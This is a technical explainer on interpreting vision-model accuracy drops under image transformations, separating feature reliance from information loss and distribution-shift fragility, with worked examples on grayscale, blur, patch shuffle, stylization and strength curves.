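# Telling feature reliance from distribution-shift fragility when a vision model fails on transformed images

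## Why an accuracy drop on transformed images is ambiguous

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "daffodil" or "fire truck". It learns from a large set of pictures that people have labeled. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of a set of color photographs, but only 60% of the same photographs after they are converted to grayscale.

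The thirty-point drop in accuracy has more than one possible explanation. The most obvious is that the classifier was using color. Researchers reason this way about many properties of images, where a property is any aspect that people can name and try to remove, such as color, texture or shape. They run a suppression test, which weakens one property in the test images and measures how far accuracy falls.

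The classifier may have used color. Perhaps it learned that daffodils are yellow and confuses them with other flowers when the yellow is removed. If so, its correct answers on ordinary photographs depend on color, which is feature reliance.

Or the conversion erased something besides color that the classifier needed. In the formula that Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, use, the gray value of a pixel is 0.29 times its red value plus 0.587 times its green value plus 0.114 times its blue value. A bright red with a red value of 200 and a dark green with a green value of 99 both come out at 58, so a red berry among dark leaves can lose its outline. A classifier that knows berries by their roundness will then fail, even if redness never counted as evidence for "berry". This is collateral loss: the transformation destroyed useful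 information other than the property under study. It is a live possibility for grayscale. Funt and Zhu (2018), in *Does Colour Really Matter?*, looked at cases that a full-color classifier got right and a grayscale classifier got wrong. In some of them the color of the object was crucial, but they suggest that color may matter even more for separating an object from its background and for working out which of two objects is in front. (Someone who studies color in the widest sense might count the lost outline as part of color. Someone who wants to know whether the model associates berries with redness would not, and has to decide this before running the test.)

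The failure could also be distribution-shift fragility, meaning that the classifier failed because the gray images were unlike those it was trained on, even though they still held everything it normally uses. A color image reaches the classifier as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A gray image usually reaches it as the same grid repeated three times. Color photographs seldom produce this combination, so the calculations inside the model may take values they never took during training.

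Finally, more than one cause may contribute to the drop. Ten points from each cause would give the same 60% as thirty points from one of them. When a photograph loses both a telling color and a familiar look, either loss alone might have been enough to make the classifier miss it, so each cause's share of the drop may not be well defined.

### Networks, distributions and accuracy

Most of the experiments use convolutional neural networks (CNNs) or vision transformers (ViTs). A CNN slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later layers apply their own filters to those records, which lets them respond to larger and more complicated arrangements. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine information from all the patches, near and far,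 using learned weights that set how much each patch counts for each other patch.

A model's training distribution is the population of images its training set is drawn from, including how common each kind of image is. The test distribution is the corresponding population for the images used to measure the model's accuracy. A distribution shift is a difference between the two, such as the one created by turning only the test images gray.

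Most of the models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring. A standard ResNet-50, the most common CNN in this literature, has a top-1 accuracy of 76% and a top-5 accuracy of 93% on ImageNet, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018).

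Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 1 in 16, or about 6%, when there are sixteen equally common classes. It matters for retained accuracy, the share of the original accuracy that survives the transformation. The classifier that went from 90% to 60% retained 67% of its accuracy. If it was choosing between only two classes, however, guessing would have given it 50%, and of the 40 points that it had above guessing it kept 10, or 25%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this correction when they compare datasets with different numbers of classes:

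retained accuracy, corrected for chance = (accuracy on transformed images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

Singh and colleagues report real figures close to the invented 90% and 60%. They took a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. It scored 97.4% in color and 64.8% in gray. When they also varied hue, saturation, contrast and brightness at random during this further training, accuracy in color barely changed, at 97.5%, while accuracy in gray rose to 78.8%. They conclude that such training makes a network depend less on color. That may well be true, since a hue that changes at random is a poor guide to the species. But the training also included oddly colored and washed-out flowers, which would make gray flowers less unfamiliar to the network even if it still used color whenever color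 was present. Either change would produce these numbers. A network they trained on the flowers from scratch fell from 92.0% in color to 16.9% in gray, and this is ambiguous too, because it may have relied more on color or may only have seen a narrower range of pictures.

### Three questions about one test

Part of the confusion comes from running together three questions that a pair of accuracies seems to answer at once.

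One question is whether any classifier could do the task with the information that remains after the transformation. For faces converted to gray, the answer seems to be yes. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023), which studies networks that match photographs of the same person, reports that the deeper networks reach comparable accuracy whether training and test images are all in color or all in gray. Gray photographs of faces therefore hold about as much usable evidence of identity as color ones. But a network trained on color faces might still use skin tone because it is available, even if a network trained only on gray faces learns to do without it.

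Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, define feature reliance as how much a model's successful recognition depends on each cue when it classifies ordinary images. It is a property of one set of learned weights, so another model with the same accuracy may rely on different cues. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction, between faithfulness to the model and faithfulness to the data, for methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. It argues that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. A test of feature reliance requires faithfulness to the model.

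A model's behavior on images unlike those it was trained on may have little to do with anything it learned. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a small example from language. A model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative still returns a judgment when a word is replaced with a placeholder that never occurred in training. It cannot have learned that judgment from the data, so the judgment depends largely on the designers' choices and on the random numbers with which training began. By the same reasoning, two copies of an image classifier that differ only in those random numbers could agree on color photographs and disagree on gray ones.

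Feature reliance concerns which features a model uses on ordinary images. A suppression test directly measures only the model's behavior on altered images, so inferring reliance from the result requires an argument.

Hase and colleagues also object to the usual framing of the problem. They say that when a single trained model's output changes, the cause is unambiguously the change to its input. Asking what the model would have done if gray images had been familiar means asking about a different model with a different training set. This seems right as a point about causes. It does not justify the simple interpretation of the accuracy drop, though, because the person running the test wants to know what the model learned to treat as evidence. By Hase and colleagues' own argument, a score that depends heavily on random starting values does not reliably show that.

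The ambiguity matters more when the drop is large. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues tested 88 networks on gray images at a fifth of normal contrast, which they wanted to use in another experiment but regarded as outside what the networks had trained on. Twelve networks scored under 50%, too low for the experiment. The other 76 lost very little accuracy, so neither color reliance nor fragility to gray can have hurt them much on this task. Grayscale often has a similarly small effect when the categories are broad. With sixteen categories, such as "bird" and "truck", Jiang and colleagues found that ten current CNNs and ViTs kept between 87.6% and 99.1% of their accuracy. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92.4% and people kept 99.9%. The flower network kept only about two thirds,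 a drop large enough to need explaining.

The pattern of accuracy loss across classes can sometimes narrow the possible explanations. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested GoogLeNet, an early CNN, on gray versions of ImageNet photographs. Precision, the share of images placed in a group that belonged there, fell by 60 points for fruits, 67 for dishes, and 3 for wheeled vehicles, but did not fall for electronic equipment. This suggests that the network lost evidence it had relied on, since a general disruption from grayness should have affected laptops as well as apples. However, the result is weaker support for color reliance than it first appears. Fruit is more brightly colored than office equipment, so a gray apple is probably further from the apples in training than a gray laptop is from the laptops. Color also does the most to distinguish one object from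 the next when fruit is on a plate or in a tree.

### Silhouettes and edge drawings

In the best-known case of this problem, the researchers recognized it themselves. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 color photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of sixteen categories, and kept only photographs that four CNNs trained on ImageNet all classified correctly. They then made three more versions of each photograph: a grayscale copy, a silhouette with the object filled in solid black, and an edge drawing reduced to thin lines by a standard edge detector. They checked every silhouette by hand. People saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and picked one of the sixteen categories. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

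| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Gray | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouette | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |

Silhouettes and edge drawings keep much of an object's shape and remove nearly all of its texture. These figures therefore fit the view that the networks rely on texture and people on shape. Geirhos and colleagues went on to argue for that view, but they did not base the argument on these figures. CNNs "tend not to cope well with domain shifts", they wrote, and the networks had learned from photographs and had never seen a sketch. People have looked at drawings since childhood, so the comparison is partly one of experience. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture indicate different classes.

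The figures suggest that the caution was justified. An edge drawing contains the object's outline and usually some of its inner contours, so it should offer at least as much shape information as a silhouette. People did better on edge drawings than on silhouettes, but all four networks did worse, and ResNet-50, the best of them on silhouettes, fell from 54% to 18%. Unfamiliarity with edge drawings explains this drop better than a shortage of shape information does. Another possible explanation is that the networks can extract shape from the borders of solid regions but not from lines, which would also be a fact about how they use shape on ordinary photographs. The gray row needs careful interpretation too, because telling sixteen broad categories apart seldom depends on color, and a white background removes most of the difficulty of finding the object.

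Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that changes to local contours greatly reduced the networks' accuracy but gave people no trouble. They concluded that the networks have some access to local shape but none to the global shape of an object. But objects with altered contours are also unfamiliar, and that could explain the drop in accuracy. This possibility has to be ruled out before the results can support a conclusion about access to shape.

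The same worry came up that year among researchers testing methods for finding the most important pixels in an image. The usual check was to delete those pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the fall might come from the lost information or from the shift in distribution, and that nobody could tell which without training a new model on the altered images. For Jiang and colleagues, a large fall can mean that the model relies strongly on the property, that the transformation removed a lot of information about the category, or both. Each account includes something the other omits, and together they give the explanations of the gray photographs above. Burgert and colleagues defend suppression tests but accept most of these explanations as limits on their own results.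 They acknowledge that no transformation isolates a property perfectly, that some add artifacts that affect a model on their own, and that some resemble changes included in a model's training.

### What depends on the answer

The right fix depends on why accuracy dropped. Suppose a classifier for photographs of skin lesions loses thirty points of accuracy when the photographs are converted to gray. If it uses the color of the lesion, it may be working as it should, since color is part of the diagnosis in some medical tasks. Burgert and colleagues found large losses in gray on most of the medical datasets they tried. If it uses the tint of the lamp in a clinic that happened to see the serious cases, it relies on a misleading property and will fail on ordinary color photographs from elsewhere. The remedy is training data without that link between tint and disease, or a different model. If it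 is merely fragile, it may have no problem with color photographs, and adding some gray images to the training data could be enough if it needs to handle them.

Mistaking fragility for reliance wastes effort on new data, but mistaking reliance for fragility is worse. If a team adds gray copies of its training images, accuracy on gray images will probably recover, because the new model has learned to classify images without color when there is none. The model may still rely on the lamp in every color photograph, and the gray test will no longer detect this. Even when fragility is the problem, adding transformed images to the training set is a limited fix. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people and networks under twelve kinds of image degradation and found that training on particular distortions does not in general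 protect a network against others.

A tester therefore first chooses a transformation and checks what it removes, then varies its strength and adds control transformations. Next, the tester trains a new model on transformed images, adapts the original model without relearning its features, and accounts for the random changes applied to the original model's training images. These steps need to come before the tester compares the model's reliance on different properties, such as shape and texture, and draws a conclusion from all the controls together.

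## Choosing a transformation and checking what it removes

A tester has to define the property before choosing a transformation, because researchers use the same word for different things. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" to mean repetitive patterns, fine surface detail and other variation over short distances. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. A photograph packed with bottles shows a bottle texture by that definition, even though each bottle has a shape. A slight blur removes the weave of a cloth but leaves the bottles almost as clear as before, so it suppresses texture in the first sense but hardly at all in the second.

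Since no operation isolates its property perfectly, the tester also needs to know what else each one removes and what it adds.

### Grayscale and channel shuffle

Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's three color values with one weighted sum, so it can erase the boundary between two different colors. The *Color conversions* page in the manual for OpenCV, an image-processing library, gives the sum as Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. With this formula, a red berry at (255, 0, 0) and a dark green leaf at (0, 130, 0) both become 76, so the berry loses its outline against the leaf.

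Scikit-image, another common library, keeps this boundary. Its manual page, *RGB to grayscale*, lists weights of 0.2125, 0.7154 and 0.0721, which turn the berry into 54 and the leaf into 93. Geirhos and colleagues used that library for their gray images, while Singh and colleagues used nearly the same weights as OpenCV, so the two studies' grayscale conversions differed slightly. No choice of weights preserves every boundary, because about 16.8 million possible colors map to only 256 grays, an average of more than 65,000 colors per gray. With scikit-image's weights, the berry would vanish against a darker leaf, at (0, 76, 0).

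Kanan and Cottrell (2012), in *Color-to-Grayscale*, tested whether the choice of grayscale formula affects recognition. They compared thirteen conversions on photographs of faces, textures and objects, and found significant differences in accuracy. In one example picture, some conversions make red berries much harder to tell from the green leaves around them. Taking the largest of the three channel values keeps the berries distinct but had the worst accuracy overall, so a conversion that preserves one kind of boundary is not necessarily the best one. They used older recognition systems with at most fifteen training images per class, and the formula mattered least on the dataset with the most training images, so the effect on a network trained on a million photographs could be smaller.

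Channel shuffle reorders the three color channels, for example by swapping red and green. It reorders the numbers in the same way for every pixel, so two pixels that differed before still differ afterward, and no boundary can vanish. With red and green swapped, the berry is (0, 255, 0) and the leaf is (130, 0, 0). Burgert and colleagues describe the operation as leaving intensity unchanged, which is true of the plain average of the three channels but not of brightness calculated with OpenCV's formula. That brightness goes from 76 to 150 for the berry and from 76 to 39 for the leaf, so the shuffle creates a strong brightness edge where there was none.

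The shuffle also gives objects false colors. A pure yellow has equal red and green and no blue, so it stays yellow in two of the six possible channel orders and turns magenta or cyan in the other four. Some daffodils therefore go through the test unchanged, while others take on a color that is evidence against their being daffodils. Making a daffodil gray only removes the evidence from color. A model that relies on color could do worse on magenta daffodils than on gray ones for that reason alone.

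### Blurs and frequency filters

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weight of a neighbor at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how far the blur reaches. Burgert and colleagues use a σ of 2 pixels and a window of 11 by 11 pixels. At that setting, smooth stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep about 1% of their contrast, and those that repeat every 16 pixels keep about three quarters. The bear's fur disappears, and its outline softens but remains. Because the blur removes detail by size, whiskers and bicycle spokes fade along with the fur. The blur also adds new colors where two colored regions meet. *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images* (Tomasi and Manduchi, 1998) shows a red jacket that acquires a broad pink-purple fringe where it meets a blue sky.

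Tomasi and Manduchi introduced the bilateral filter to smooth images without blurring their edges. It multiplies the distance weight by a second weight, exp(−Δ²/2σᵣ²), where Δ is the difference between the two pixels' values and σᵣ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 50 gray levels, a neighbor that differs by 10 keeps 98% of its distance weight, and one that differs by 100 keeps 14%. The filter therefore averages a bright pixel near an edge mostly with other bright pixels, which keeps the edge sharp. In one example, it smooths a kitten's fur but keeps the whiskers, although they are much thinner than the window. In another, it removes the fine texture of two onions and introduces an artifact that Tomasi and Manduchi call a "graphics-like appearance".

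The bilateral filter separates strong contrast from weak contrast, not shape from texture, so it preserves a zebra's high-contrast stripes but blurs the faint outline of a fawn in dry grass. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance, which Burgert and colleagues set to 170. At that setting, a neighbor that differs by 100 levels in a gray image still gets 84% of the weight it would get from distance alone. (In a color image an edge may count for more, depending on how the software combines the differences in the three channels.) Their distance setting of 75 pixels is much wider than the 11-pixel window, so all positions in the window count almost equally. Where contrast is low, the filter therefore averages 11-pixel neighborhoods nearly evenly, which blurs a faint outline more than their Gaussian blur does.

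Fourier filters remove or weaken some of an image's spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave, and the inverse transform turns the filtered waves back into an image. A low-pass filter removes or weakens the narrow waves, which keeps the broad areas of light and dark. Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter that weakens waves gradually as they get narrower. A sharp cutoff removes all waves below a set width, but it leaves faint ripples beside every edge, which could be mistaken for texture. A high-pass filter removes the broad waves and keeps thin lines and other fine detail. It also removes the average brightness and most of the color of large areas. The pixel values then center on zero, so the tester has to add a uniform gray to display the image.

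These filters are well suited to studying a band of spatial frequencies, which they remove almost exactly, apart from rounding and clipping. They are much less suitable for studying shape or texture. A sharp outline contains every spatial frequency, so each filter removes only part of it. A high-pass image, for example, contains both the outline of the bear and its fur.

### Patch shuffle and grid distortion

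Patch shuffle cuts the image into equal squares and puts them back in random order. Burgert and colleagues use a 3 by 3 grid to suppress global shape (the outline and the arrangement of large parts) and a 6 by 6 grid to suppress local shape (the form of the parts). In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares of the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling doesn't change pixel values, so the overall mix of colors stays exactly the same, and fine texture survives inside each square.

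How much shape the shuffle removes depends on the size of the object. The cuts divide an elephant that fills the frame into about thirty pieces, but a bird 30 pixels across may stay whole inside one square. Shuffling also puts squares of lawn between squares of dog, which makes the dog harder to find as well as to recognize. It creates a straight, sharp border wherever bright sky lands next to dark fur. In a control test, Burgert and colleagues drew such borders onto unshuffled images, which lowered their models' accuracy somewhat, though less than the full shuffle did. Their alternative, patch rotation, turns each square in place, which leaves every part roughly where it was but still cuts contours at the same borders.

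Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion because of these borders and the mixing of object and background. Grid distortion lays a coarse grid over the image, moves its points by random amounts, and stretches the image between them to fit. Proportions change and straight lines bend, but neighboring points mostly stay neighbors, so a dog's ear is still attached to its head and a wheel is still a closed loop. Some shape information therefore survives even strong distortion. The stretching also makes texture coarser in some places and finer in others.

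### Four scores and their limits

Burgert and colleagues check their operations with four scores, each comparing grayscale versions of the original and transformed images.

Local variance is meant to measure texture. Divide the image into windows of 11 by 11 pixels, compute the variance of the pixel values in each, and average over the windows. The score is that average for the transformed image divided by the average for the original, capped at 1:

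local variance = min(1, average variance, transformed / average variance, original)

High-frequency energy is also meant to measure texture. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, and the measure is the share of their total squared amplitude that belongs to waves with more than 11 cycles across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, these waves are shorter than about 20 pixels. The score is again the transformed value divided by the original value, capped at 1. An eye or a distant car wheel can be that small, so the score falls when small parts disappear as well as when texture does.

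Edge similarity is one of the two shape scores. A Sobel filter measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, which produces a map of the edges. The score is the structural similarity index between the original image's edge map and the transformed image's. This index compares the average, contrast and pattern of the maps in small windows, and equals 1 for identical maps.

Gradient correlation, the other shape score, keeps the direction of brightness changes. It is the average of two correlations between the two images, one for horizontal brightness changes and one for vertical.

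A good texture suppressor should score low on the first two and high on the last two, and a good shape suppressor should do the reverse. Burgert and colleagues computed the scores on 800 ImageNet photographs, and Jiang and colleagues computed them for grayscale and grid distortion.

| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
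| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 | Burgert and colleagues |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 | Burgert and colleagues |
| Box blur (equal weights) | 0.237 | 0.148 | 0.436 | 0.289 | Burgert and colleagues |
| Patch shuffle, 6 by 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 | Burgert and colleagues |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 | Burgert and colleagues |
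| Grid distortion | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.223 | 0.015 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Grayscale | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.995 | Jiang and colleagues |

The scores are reproducible. Jiang and colleagues also measured Gaussian blur at the same settings, and their four values are all within 0.05 of those in the table.

Of the two texture suppressors, the bilateral filter preserves brightness gradients much better than Gaussian blur but leaves about half of the local variance. A small accuracy loss under the bilateral filter may therefore mean that the model used the remaining texture, and a large loss under Gaussian blur may come from damaged edges.

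The perfect texture scores for patch shuffle are weak evidence that it preserves texture, because the new borders between squares add variance and high-frequency energy. The scores are capped at 1, so they don't show any increase above the original. With a 6 by 6 grid of squares in a 224-pixel image, more than two fifths of the 11-pixel windows contain a border. A score of 1.000 shows only that the transformed image has at least as much variance as the original. An operation that replaced much of the real texture with an equal amount of artificial edge would get the same score.

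The scores also cannot show whether a color boundary has been lost. The berry and the leaf have the same gray value under OpenCV's formula, so converting the original to gray before the comparison removes the boundary between them. Grayscale would therefore score near 1, as it does in the table, whether or not the conversion had erased any outlines.

Reducing the contrast of an image exposes another weakness in the scores. If an image's pixels have an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, moving every pixel halfway toward the average makes all the patterns fainter but removes none of them. By the published formulas, local variance falls to 0.25. High-frequency energy, measured as a share of total energy, falls only to about 0.29 because the total includes the average brightness, which has not changed. Gradient correlation stays at 1, and edge similarity is about 0.64. Burgert and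 colleagues average the scores in pairs, which would give this image 0.27 for texture and 0.82 for shape, compared with 0.52 and 0.80 for the bilateral filter. Halving the contrast would thus count as the better texture suppressor on both scales, although it removes no texture in either sense.

Jiang and colleagues give a counterexample for the shape scores. They moved an image five pixels sideways, which sharply lowered edge similarity and gradient correlation even though the object kept its shape and category. The scores fall because they compare the two images pixel by pixel. A sharp edge is only a few pixels wide, so after the shift it lines up with a flat region in the original. Grid distortion also moves edges, which must account for part of its gradient correlation of 0.015. That value shows that few edges stayed in place, but it is weak evidence of how much of the shape a viewer could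 still recognize.

The four scores are still useful for catching an operation that fails to do what it should, or one that badly damages edges when it should affect only texture. They do not measure how much information about the category is left. Jiang and colleagues propose a separate index for that, based on how well simple image measurements distinguish the categories.

### Stylization and the BagNet check

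Stylization repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. Geirhos and colleagues used a fast method called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, which Huang and Belongie published in 2017. A pretrained network first converts both the photograph and the painting into feature maps, the records of its filters' responses. AdaIN then adjusts the photograph's map for each filter:

new response = painting's SD × (photo's response − photo's average) / photo's SD + painting's average

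where SD is the standard deviation of the filter's responses across positions. Suppose a filter for diagonal strokes has an average response of 2 and an SD of 1 in the photograph, and an average of 5 and an SD of 3 in the painting. A position where the photograph's response was 4, two SDs above average, gets a new response of 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, which is two SDs above the painting's average. A second network converts the adjusted maps back into an image.

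Stylization leaves a filter's stronger-than-usual responses in the same places, so large outlines tend to survive. It takes the general level and spread of the responses from the painting. This replaces the photograph's texture with brush strokes and also replaces much of its color, so stylization does not suppress texture alone.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to all of ImageNet and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. They stylized each photograph once, at full strength, using a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, so the new texture carries no information about the class. They chose AdaIN over the method behind their cue-conflict images partly because that method would have taken far too long on so many photographs. They also wanted the training images and the cue-conflict test images to come from different techniques, so that their results would not depend on the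 quirks of one.

A check on stylization has to test whether the fine detail in the stylized images still predicts the class. Local variance and high-frequency energy can't show this, because brush strokes are full of fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues instead used BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small image patches, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet can combine evidence from many patches, but it cannot use the relations between distant parts of an object. If stylization has removed the local evidence, a BagNet should be unable to learn the task from stylized images.

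Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on ordinary ImageNet, then did the same on Stylized-ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy was 70.0% on ImageNet and 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet for the 9-pixel BagNet, 80.3% and 29.3% for the 17-pixel version, and 86.4% and 48.9% for the 33-pixel version. The drop was much smaller for an unrestricted ResNet-50, which suggests that stylization preserved information spread over larger distances.

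Training on stylized images was essential to this check. The 9-pixel BagNet scored 10.0% on stylized images when trained on them, but only 1.4% when trained on ordinary photographs. The lower score alone would have made it seem that the stylized images contained almost no local evidence.

However, stylization did not remove everything local. Five random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 0.5% of the time, so 10.0% is twenty times the chance level. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain a beak or an eye, which many people would call shape, and such parts probably contribute to the 33-pixel version's 48.9%. The low scores may also reflect how the networks were trained. Geirhos and colleagues trained the BagNets with the same settings as the ResNet-50, but a small-patch network might need longer training or different settings to learn from such varied images. The check therefore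 gives a lower limit on the local evidence that remains.

The same idea applies to other operations. The tester builds a classifier that can use only the property in question and checks whether it can still learn the task after the transformation. For channel shuffle, this could be a classifier that receives only the number of pixels of each color. If the tester always swaps the same two channels, the classifier can do exactly as well as before, because different colors remain different after the swap. A fixed swap therefore makes colors unfamiliar without removing any information about them, while shuffling the channels in a random order for each image removes some of that information.

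### A checklist before the first run

1. Record the software, the formula and every setting. "Converted to grayscale" does not tell a reader whether the berry still had an outline, and "bilateral filter" covers everything from a light smoothing to something close to an ordinary blur.

2. Use two operations for each property, and choose them so that they go wrong in different ways. Grayscale and channel shuffle are a good pair for color, because the first can erase boundaries and the second keeps them but adds false colors. Gaussian blur and the bilateral filter work for texture, since one softens strong edges and the other mostly spares them. For shape, Burgert and colleagues pair patch shuffle with patch rotation, but both cut the image into squares and add borders. Patch shuffle and grid distortion make a better pair. If both operations lower accuracy by a similar amount, a flaw that only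 one of them has is unlikely to be the reason. Both may still make the images unfamiliar, so agreement does not rule out distribution-shift fragility. If they disagree, the difference is a clue. Burgert and colleagues found that on a dataset of skin lesions, channel shuffle hurt accuracy more than grayscale did, which could mean that false colors misled the model.

3. Look at the transformed images next to the originals, with examples from every class. Geirhos and colleagues found that they could not fully automate their silhouettes, because it takes knowledge of the object to decide that a car wheel should be filled in and a doughnut's hole should not. Things to look for are outlines that have vanished, small objects that sit undamaged inside one square of a patch shuffle, colored fringes, and images that the operation has hardly changed.

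4. Ask people to classify the transformed images. Burgert and colleagues showed theirs to twenty participants for a fifth of a second each. Relative to their accuracy on the originals, the participants kept 97.9% after the bilateral filter, 96.5% after a patch shuffle with nine squares and 76.3% with thirty-six. When people succeed, enough usable information has survived for the task, so a model's failure cannot be put down to images that nobody could classify. But the people may be using different evidence from the model, such as an eye and a nose where the model used the outline. The result also holds only for the task they did. These participants chose among sixteen broad categories, and the experimenters had mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Telling similar dog breeds apart would need its own test, and medical images would need participants who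 can read them. Human failure is harder to interpret, because the images may be unfamiliar to people too.

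## Varying the strength and adding control transformations

The same transformation can support opposite conclusions at different strengths. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled the squares of a 3 by 3 grid, their ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy, slightly more than the 80% it kept after a bilateral filter had weakened the texture. With a 6 by 6 grid it kept only 28%. A tester who tried only the 3 by 3 grid would have concluded that the network relies on shape about as little as on texture, while one who tried only the 6 by 6 grid would have concluded that it relies heavily on shape. Burgert and colleagues reasonably treat the two grids as tests of different properties, global and local shape, but there is no particular reason to stop at a 6 by 6 grid.

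Accuracy drops caused by noise can depend even more on the strength chosen. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which adds noise in one band of spatial frequencies at a time, reports that halving the noise shrank the drops by roughly two orders of magnitude, which would reduce a 30-point drop to about 0.3 points.

### Building a strength curve

A strength curve shows how much accuracy a model retains at each strength of one transformation. Correcting for chance matters most at the highest strengths, where accuracy often approaches that of random guessing.

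Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, with its highest-scoring category counted as its answer. With the 6 by 6 grid, it classified 34.7% correctly, which is 36.1% of its original accuracy. Guessing among sixteen categories would get 6.25% right, so correcting for chance lowers the retained accuracy to (34.7 − 6.25) / (96.2 − 6.25), or about 32%. With the 3 by 3 grid, the same correction only lowers it from 88% to 87%.

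The lower figures of 28% and 83% come from a stricter rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network assigned more than half of its probability to the right category. A network that spread its probability evenly would score zero under that rule, so subtracting 6.25 for chance would be a mistake. The tester has to choose the rule for counting answers before calculating chance.

The settings should be closest together where accuracy changes fastest. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested contrast at 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1% of the original. Eight evenly spaced levels over the same range would include only one below 15%.

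The zero-strength images should go through every other processing step. In the noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues first converted each photograph to gray and reduced its contrast to 30%, so the baseline should be a low-contrast gray image without noise. The file format can also affect results. When the images in the contrast experiment were saved losslessly, the networks did better on average and people gained 2.7 points.

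Small bumps in an accuracy curve may be chance. Each person in the contrast and noise experiments saw 160 images per level, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. A model can classify the same large set of images at every level, so differences between levels do not come from using different photographs.

For low-pass filtering, repeatedly shrinking and enlarging the image is a poor way to increase the strength. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026), which studies whether outsiders can tell which images a model trained on, points out that five halvings reduce a 32 by 32 image to a single color. Any accuracy left at that point reflects which colors are common in which class. The paper instead multiplies each wave in the image by

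1 / (1 + (ρ/r)²ⁿ)

where ρ is the wave's frequency, r is the cutoff and n sets how steeply the filter falls. With n = 2, a wave at the cutoff keeps half its amplitude and a wave at twice the cutoff keeps about 6%. The tester can move r in steps of any size, and the filter does not shift the image sideways.

### What the shape of the curve suggests

Reliance would produce a gradual decline if the transformation removes the property little by little. Fragility would too, because stronger settings usually make the images less like the training set. Averaging also smooths the curve, since the model's answer may change suddenly at a different strength for each photograph.

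A graded version of grayscale shows how little a smooth curve can settle. It mixes each pixel with its own gray value, where s is the share of gray:

new pixel = (1 − s) × original pixel + s × gray value

With OpenCV's weights and s = 0.9, the red berry at (255, 0, 0) becomes (94, 69, 69) and the dark green leaf at (0, 130, 0) becomes (69, 82, 69). Anyone who knows s can recover the original colors, apart from rounding, because the mixing leaves each pixel's gray value unchanged. The berry and the leaf become the same gray, 76, only at s = 1. Lost information therefore does not explain a steady fall in accuracy as s goes from 0 to 0.9. The model may use color and be getting a weaker signal, or it may simply do badly on faded pictures.

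A sudden collapse suggests that the transformation crossed some limit. The limit may be in the images. If all the digits in a dataset have strokes of similar width, a blur much wider than a stroke erases nearly all of them at once. The limit may also be in the model, if its later layers stop working properly once the early responses leave their usual range. Or the collapse may only look sudden because the tested settings were too far apart, in which case testing more settings around the drop will show a gradual decline.

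An early plateau, where accuracy drops at weak settings and then holds steady, suggests that the property matters for some images and that the model has other evidence for the rest. A flower classifier might misclassify daffodils as color fades but still recognize orchids by their shape. An artifact that appears in full at the weakest setting gives the same curve, as does an operation that stops removing more as its strength increases. For example, a bilateral filter with an 11-pixel window approaches a plain average over that window as its tolerance rises, after which raising the tolerance further changes almost nothing. Plotting a measure of what the operation removes, such as local variance, beside the accuracy will show where the operation stops removing more.

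### People and networks as images get harder

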